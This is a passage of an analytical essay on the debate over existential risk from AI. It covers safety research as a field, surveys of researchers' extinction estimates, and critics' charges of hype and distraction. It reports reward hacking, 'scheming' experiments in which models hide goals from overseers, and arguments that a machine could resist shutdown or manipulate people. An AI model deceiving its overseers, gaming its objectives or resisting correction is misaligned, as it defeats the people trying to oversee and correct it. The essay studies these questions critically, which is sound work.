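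Researchers have replied that conventional publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months, about the time the fastest conferences take, is "like three years in the rest of the world". Machine-learning researchers of every kind now release papers before review, so the safety community is not unusual in this. But speed is not the only reason, which weakens the argument. When David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, their reasons included not knowing how to write machine-learning papers and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.

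The community's isolation wasn't entirely its own choice. Krueger says most academics saw the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares academics' suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Ahmed found that many members mainly wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas without stigma. People whose colleagues won't discuss a subject naturally form their own forums, which give those colleagues another reason to stay away.

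This seems to be easing. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Transformer also reports that American federal agencies still have little interest in funding alignment research. Ahmed mentions grants of about $20 million through the National Science Foundation, but credits the community's own efforts for them.

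### Making rogue AI observable

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented at the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, takes a kinder view of the field's confusion. It combines an analysis of safety experiments with a map of who publishes with whom and a study of job advertisements. It places AI safety in a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments exchange people, money and prestige. Researchers with mixed credentials connect these groups. On this account, the field's ambiguities are useful and needn't be signs of immaturity or deception. A vague term lets a professor and a company work on the same experiment for different reasons.

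The paper also describes four ways experiments make speculative risks "tangible". Roughly, a behavioural signature is an observable action that researchers take as a sign of a hidden tendency, such as deceiving an overseer. A microcosm is a small artificial world in which the feared event can happen harmlessly. An existence proof is a single case that shows something is possible, and a stress test puts a system under extreme conditions to see whether it misbehaves.

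Researchers already had real examples of reward hacking in 2016. Amodei and colleagues reported that learning programs were finding and exploiting glitches to win video games. They also cited a program that imitates evolution, which researchers had used to design a circuit for keeping time. The circuit instead worked as a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Nobody had told these programs to cheat, so the cases show that a search for high scores can produce such behaviour by itself. Both cases were harmless, and neither involved a machine resisting people.

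More recent experiments look for "scheming", in which an AI system pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The results are harder to interpret because researchers have to infer a hidden goal from what the system does or writes.

Critics object to reading such behaviour as an early stage of rebellion. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who compare studies of AI "scheming" with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists saw more than was there. The researchers argue that people already worried about AI may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours", and that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. They don't dismiss the danger, and they want better experiments on it.

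Their objection is strongest where an experiment depends on interpreting a model's goals. It matters less for the video games and the circuit, where anyone can see that the program met its target in a way nobody intended. Predicting catastrophe from these results also requires assuming that the tendency persists as models improve, that they become able to defeat correction, and that people keep giving them access. Demonstrating a particular behaviour supports the claim that it is possible, but can't establish the probability that AI will kill everyone.

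### Employers and evaluators

People also began to build careers in the field. Christiano, who had held a 2015 grant and helped write *Concrete Problems*, later worked at OpenAI and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Transformer describes him as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of his nonprofit's projects became METR, a separate organization that evaluates the most advanced AI models.

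METR belongs to the community Ahmed worries about. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from organizations linked to effective altruism. An evaluator with that background might judge former colleagues too leniently or be too ready to see danger.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that safety researchers chose projects with this in mind. Claims about how good AI would become reportedly faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides. These are anonymous accounts from one company. If they are accurate, OpenAI's published safety research probably understates the problems its researchers find.

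## What surveys of AI researchers show

Papers and petitions show what some researchers think, but not how many agree with them. For years people tried to measure agreement by collecting names. In 2015 Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered a sceptic's list with its own list of eminent researchers who were worried, but doubted that "dueling lists of luminaries" represented the disagreement fairly. Both sides could always find a few eminent researchers to list. A survey can show which side is in the minority, so each side cites surveys as evidence that its opponents are the outliers.

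### The first polls

In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported an early poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Michie's brief summary, quoted in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. AI researchers published almost nothing on the subject in those years, so some may have held a view they rarely wrote down.

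In a survey run in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The answers differed greatly between the groups surveyed.

| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
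|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

The second group strongly influenced the overall figure of 18%, since it supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Its members had come to Oxford for conferences that Müller and Bostrom organized or hosted. When Luke Muehlhauser summarized the survey for the World Economic Forum, he used only the replies from the most cited authors and reported 8%. That was the better choice for a claim about leading AI scientists, but the 8% figure is based on just 29 people.

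Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (2015) misread the 18%, an average of the probabilities respondents gave, as a share of experts. The average would also be 18% if every respondent had answered 18%, in which case none would have expected a catastrophe.

### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years,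 and 25% chose never.

Etzioni added the last two groups together because he considered anything more than 25 years away to be beyond the foreseeable horizon. By that definition, 92.5% of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. That September, he concluded in *MIT Technology Review* that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so by Etzioni's reasoning, both Russell and Bostrom counted as unworried. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

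They were right that a question about dates can't measure belief in a danger, but their own statistic was weaker. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers who answered Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That group had 29 people, and the statistic combined existential catastrophe with outcomes that were merely bad.

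The two surveys hardly conflicted, since most respondents in both expected a long wait. The dispute was largely about who could speak for the field. The subtitle of Etzioni's article appealed to "the people who should really know", and he quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He apologized for the quotation in his response to Dafoe and Russell.

### The AI Impacts surveys

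Dafoe was already working on a larger survey with Katja Grace, John Salvatier and others, the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley. They wrote to 1,634 machine-learning researchers and got 352 replies. Grace has repeated the survey with nearly identical questions, and the 2022 survey had 738 respondents. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed everyone they could find who had published the year before at six leading conferences and journals. They offered $50 each, and 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those they reached.

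Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still listed the survey's results as "coming soon" in October 2025, so the latest detailed figures date from October 2023.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction:

| The probability of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from... | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
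| future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, answered 10% or more.

These figures had barely changed since 2022, although Hinton and Bengio had publicly changed their minds in the meantime. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Only about 150 people had answered each extinction question in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a small rise. But they show no sign that ordinary researchers became more pessimistic in the year when politicians began to take the warning seriously.

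Researchers who accept that catastrophe is possible don't necessarily want to work on preventing it. In 2016 Grace's team asked about the problem of badly specified goals, as Russell had described it. According to Slate Star Codex, 63% of respondents thought this problem was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. By 2023 a majority rated the problem as very important or among the most important in the field, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Respondents still didn't generally think the problem was more valuable to work on than others in AI.

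Also in 2023, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. This suggests how a researcher could take the danger seriously and still find the public debate embarrassing.

### How the same answers produce different headlines

A median of 5% seems hard to reconcile with nearly half of researchers answering 10% or more. Suppose 11 researchers give these probabilities of extinction:

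0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, **5%**, 10%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 75%

The median is the middle answer, the sixth, or 5%. Five of the 11, or 45%, answered 10% or more. The mean is the sum of the answers, 178, divided by 11, which is 16.2%. These invented numbers closely match the real answers to the first question in the table.

A newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at only 5%, that nearly half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, or that their average estimate is about one in six. Reporting that 16% of researchers expect extinction would repeat Naked Security's mistake, because 16% is the average estimate and only one of the 11 researchers thinks extinction is more likely than not.

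The mean depends heavily on a few high answers. Without the two highest, it falls from 16.2% to 5.9%, while the median stays at 5%. The median therefore better describes the typical researcher. But it would also stay at 5% if the two most worried researchers had answered 100%, so it doesn't show how alarmed the minority is. Advocates on either side seldom have a reason to report both figures along with the share of answers above 10%, though doing so would take only one more sentence.

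### Wording

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general. Yet in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the mean estimate was 19.4% for loss of control and 16.2% for AI in general. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but with samples this large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred times. Naming a specific cause probably raised the estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine.

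The wording of a question affects answers about dates much more. In 2023 researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

In the most extreme case, a related study of college graduates by Karger and colleagues, some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in percentages. Researchers who write 5% may therefore just mean that the risk is small. Grace replies that somebody who meant one in a million would round to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. This is a fair reply, though nobody seems to have tested AI researchers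 with the same examples and answer format.

Grace concedes that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and that some written comments suggest respondents were thinking mainly of disempowerment. So a headline that presents their answers as estimates of "extinction" is overstated.

The meaning of "catastrophe" varies even more. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the definition of catastrophic included losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so a wave of fraud could qualify without killing anyone. This broad definition helps explain why the result sounds far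 more alarming than anything in Grace's surveys.

### Who answers and who doesn't

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because of the questions on extinction. Grace also found that the median was the same, 5%, among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be the reason the overall median is that high.

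Researchers who find the whole subject absurd may also refuse to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They pressed 28 other people who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to settle anything. Grace guesses from a tiny informal poll that objections of this kind might account for a tenth of those who don't reply. If she is right, all of these people would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers Grace received, which is still 5%. The bias would have to be several times larger than her guess to bring the median close to zero, which nobody can rule out when 85% of researchers didn't reply.

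Changing the population surveyed has a much bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) describes a survey that asked people attending an event on AI risk a slightly adapted version of Grace's first question. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. The adapted wording and two more years of AI progress may explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public, let alone of AI researchers.

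### Probability and worry

A survey by University College London seems to contradict Grace's results. Its team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Karanam calls this "a clear corrective to the media hype".

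The UCL survey corrects the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. It doesn't show that they consider extinction very unlikely, because the team asked for their single greatest worry and not for a probability. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which already exists. Grace and colleagues found much the same ranking when they asked about concern, with 86% of their respondents saying the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

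The 3% also depends on how the UCL team categorized the answers. The team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. Some of those answers had nothing to do with catastrophe, so the right figure is between 3% and 10.4%, a small minority either way.

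Grace criticizes the UCL survey for a response rate of 4% and for apparently discarding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs the rival survey, but a response rate that low is a real weakness.

### Experts, forecasters and the public

Comparisons between experts and the public usually fail because the two groups answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by asking several groups the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, so it includes people who don't do AI research.

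In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, compared with 35% among the general public.

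The experts gave much lower probabilities to anything close to an AI catastrophe. They estimated the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly enough by then to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Much of the disagreement over catastrophe may therefore be about how fast AI will improve.

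### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

People who fear an AI catastrophe often suspect that unworried researchers haven't read the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this suspicion in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Their answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

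The results of this small survey could be reported as evidence of either concern or skepticism. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain technical terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. The term refers to Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to resist shutdown. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it.

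The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. They know the vocabulary from their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried. A sceptic could even use Field's reasoning to attribute concern to ignorance, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

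If ignorance were the main cause, reading the arguments should change people's minds. Field randomly assigned participants to read a short text by Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner (a vivid near-future scenario), or a *Wired* article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against ignorance as the main cause, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it. Grace's result is stronger evidence, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, perhaps because reading has a small effect or because worried people read more.

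The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a longer test, held in April and May 2023, in which 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI took part in eight weeks of structured argument. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, so the sceptics had heard the arguments, but the two sides remained far apart. The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in the field, and the organizers had picked both groups because they disagreed strongly.

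## The charge that extinction warnings are hype or a distraction

The sceptics in that eight-week exercise disputed how likely an AI catastrophe is. Since 2023, many public critics have objected to the warnings themselves, arguing that they are unscientific speculation, distract people from harm AI already does, serve AI companies, or express an ideology.

Critics often make several of these charges at once. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, calls the danger a "speculative hypothesis" and an "ideological distraction", and says it helps dominant firms escape regulation. But only the charge of speculation is about whether the danger is real. A warning could be well founded and still draw money away from other problems, and a company could profit from a warning that is true.

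### Unscientific speculation

According to this argument, policy should rest on claims that can be tested against evidence. Claims about superintelligent machines can't be tested, because no such machines exist, so governments shouldn't base policy on them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds a similar view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes her as calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative".

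El Louadi tries to test the warnings against the record. He writes that in the 60 years since Good described an intelligence explosion, no machine had shown sustained self-improvement, and that human researchers had designed every major advance of 2023 to 2025. He reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose sharply. This slowdown is weak evidence, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains on any exam shrink as scores approach that limit. The record also ends in November 2025, and El Louadi's description of AI models as "narrow" looked outdated within a year. By October 2026, Alexander (2026) had pointed out in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that an OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

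Bareis and colleagues looked for hidden assumptions in 81 academic papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, noting how it defined AI, how it estimated dates and probabilities, and what it assumed about the rest of the world. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Many calculated probabilities. One gave a 5% chance of human-level AI within a few years, and another estimated that a particular design could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritize.

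These are real faults, but a badly argued paper can still have a true conclusion. The complaint about consciousness also does not address the better-known argument, made by thinkers from Wiener to Russell, that to be dangerous a machine needs only a goal and the means to pursue it. One author in the sample, the philosopher David Thorstad, did challenge the substance, arguing that hardware progress was slowing, research was yielding less for the same effort, and an intelligence explosion would therefore run into physical limits.

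In 2023, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accused people who fear AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", a remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). This is a good point, because a forecast that requires several uncertain steps is less likely to be true than any one of them. If it needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the forecast has about a 33% chance of being true. But a one-in-three chance of extinction would be terrifying, and if there are several routes to disaster, the total risk is higher than the risk from any one of them.

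In the same passage, Pinker did boundary-work by calling the discussion "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, "real AI" and other knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". But Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, had been part of that discussion for a decade.

Pinker's simplest objection, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), was that if people can imagine a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer, the remedy is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat not building it as one of several "checkpoints" at which people could intervene, along with refusing to give a machine control of weapons and switching it off. They doubt that the later checkpoints would work, since a superintelligence could manipulate people or make its own money on financial markets. This reply depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence, which already assumes that the machine is better than people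 at nearly everything. Their stronger reply is that the 2023 letter calling for a pause was an attempt to use an early checkpoint. Pinker's remedy is a poor reason to ignore such warnings, because the people giving them are asking companies to follow it.

### Distraction from present harms

The charge of distraction became prominent in 2023. A *Nature* editorial that year asked people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI posed risks in the present. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch argued similarly. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning like this:

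1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today.

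Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, not only AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risks, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also question the second premise, because concern about one danger can increase concern about others. They cite evidence that AI ethics organizations continued to receive funding and that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew.

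They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, removing prejudice and abuse from training data might be a priority for someone worried about bias but useless against a machine that resists control.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter, so he isn't a neutral judge. A more serious weakness is that the trends can't show whether interest in present harms would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

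In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. They showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

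This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make readers worry less about others. However, the experiments measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, and they didn't test effects on budgets. Critics are also concerned about grants and legislators' time, which are limited. The charge is therefore much weaker as a claim about public opinion than as a claim about budgets.

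### Benefits to AI companies

The third charge is that extinction warnings are a form of marketing or lobbying for AI companies, whose heads have repeated them. A warning that AI could end humanity may persuade investors and customers that the companies' products are powerful enough to be worth buying. It may also lead politicians to neglect the harm AI does now, or to regulate in ways that keep out smaller rivals.

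*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this charge by contrasting the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking and decided to call for more research instead of disputing the findings directly. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something "radically different" by drawing attention to future dangers so that present ones look small.

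Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly a sequence of events. He finds no mention of societal collapse in American and European policy documents written before the ChatGPT boom, such as those from 2016 and 2021. In September 2023, von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had drawn up. He adds that none of the executives who had called for a moratorium that March, including Musk, observed it.

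The same events would have followed if GPT-4 had simply frightened people. Ignoring the moratorium doesn't prove bad faith either, since a company that stops alone mostly helps its competitors. Kayser-Bril attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, without mentioning the hundreds of researchers who also signed it. He doubts, however, that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked.

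Swoboda and colleagues also mention tobacco, but draw the opposite conclusion. Tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and a company that advertised a threat to humanity would invite regulation. The comparison establishes that AI companies are behaving unusually, but not whether they are being cunning or sincere.

The history of individual beliefs is better evidence for that. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, collects examples in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Dario Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories under an international body.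 The adviser recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

Alexander also cites people with nothing to sell. In the 2024 round of Grace's survey, over half of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Some company employees have given up money to speak, including Coxon, who probably lost equity worth millions of dollars.

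This refutes the idea that companies invented the danger to sell chatbots. Alexander goes further and says that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, but he doesn't compare the two groups to support this. A sincere belief can also be profitable. *The AGI Mythology*, a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of the charge that doesn't depend on motives. It argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to "speed along industry development". Amodei fits this description well, since he feared an arms race in 2017 and now runs one of the leading companies in it.

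The subtitle of the science writer Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) calls AI extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry". Ball argues that journalists failed to question Coxon's warning because Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He is right that the press rarely asked where the claim came from. But his own examples of earlier warnings include those of Hawking, a physicist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, and Wiener and Good published theirs half a century before OpenAI existed. The industry could have amplified the story and profited from it without being its source.

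Some people who play down the danger also have commercial interests in AI. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, argued that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Alexander notes that LeCun, who dismisses the danger, runs a $3 billion AI company. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount these reassurances for the same reason.

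### Longtermism and TESCREAL

The fourth charge is about the values of the people giving the warnings. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because many more people may live then than now. On this view, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future lives.

One argument for the charge is that many people who warn of extinction hold longtermist or related views, which would lead them to put preventing even a remote chance of extinction ahead of relieving present suffering. On this argument, the high priority they give to extinction comes from their ideology, and people who don't share it needn't accept that priority.

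Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote the best-known version, published in *First Monday* in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for what they consider a bundle of overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the bundle to 20th-century eugenics and argue that it motivates both the race to build human-level AI and the campaign to make it safe.

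Part of this history is well documented, including the extropians' influence on Yudkowsky and Bostrom and effective altruists' funding of AI safety research. Some academic literature also fits the description. Bareis and colleagues found one paper proposing that humanity prepare robot "heirs" in case it dies out, but another dismissed longtermism as "utter folly".

But you don't have to be a longtermist to worry about extinction. At a probability of 1%, the expected deaths among people now alive are reason enough. Longtermism makes a difference when the probability is tiny. At one in a million, the expected toll among living people is 8,000, about as many as die on the world's roads in two or three days, and only the value of future generations could make it a top priority. The charge therefore has force against people who argue from tiny probabilities, but little against Coxon, who feared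 for people alive in this decade, or Hinton, who considers 10% a reasonable estimate of the risk.

The label TESCREAL also covers people who want opposite things. Bareis and colleagues say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. Yet Andreessen wants AI development to go faster, and in 2023 he compared people who believe in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult. The label may describe an intellectual ancestry he shares with the people he was mocking, but it can't be used to predict what someone thinks governments should do.

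### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

Many who make these charges work in AI ethics, and many who answer them work in AI safety. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel over the March 2023 letter as the start of an "identity-based conflict" between people concerned about existing harms and those concerned about future ones.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart the two fields are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. When they classified these by counting keywords, about 45% contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

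Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Random pairing between two groups of about equal size would give around 50%. The links between the fields also depended on very few people and papers. 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of those links, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one category rose to 90.7%.

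Another of their results makes the divide look less severe. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both safety and ethics terms. The keyword method probably inflates this figure, since one stray term is enough to class an author as "mixed". The co-author network shows that the two fields rarely do research together, but it can't show whether they are hostile, since specialists in any two subjects mostly work with their own colleagues.

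Roytburg and Miller describe complaints from both sides. Ethics researchers object to "deferred justice", in which people already harmed by AI must wait until a speculative danger has been dealt with. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague to build into a model. Safety and ethics researchers also diagnose failures differently. If a hiring program rejects women, a safety researcher may look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher may ask whose decisions the program learned from and who chose to use it.

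### Critics and warners on one another

Critics of the warnings often question whether computer scientists are the right people to judge the risk. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, published a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025 on whether AI threatens human existence. He found that participants in the debate couldn't agree on what artificial general intelligence means, and argued that society shapes how far AI can go. He told Georgia Tech, his university, that computer scientists are overwhelmed by AI's success and "not very good at placing it into a social and historical context".

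The argument about society is relevant, because laws and customers affect what companies build. The remark about computer scientists is boundary-work, and it assigns the question to policy specialists like Mueller. Ball does something similar when he introduces Coxon as a "junior researcher" aged 27. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the writer Eryk Salvaggio compares attending a conference on the dangers of advanced AI to sitting through a service of someone else's religion. The comparison places the warnings outside science without identifying an error in them.

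People who give the warnings also question their critics' credibility, usually by calling them uninformed. A commenter on the forum post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* regretted that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing familiarity with "core AI concepts" such as instrumental convergence and corrigibility (a machine's willingness to accept correction). These terms come from the AI safety community, and many AI researchers don't know them either. Another commenter made the better objection that Pinker had mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", which the argument doesn't require. Russell had already told LeCun this.

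The dispute became personal in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Alexander accused him of promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventional lives. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he denied attacking anyone personally and called debates "a spectator sport". He repeated that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and his first example was a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

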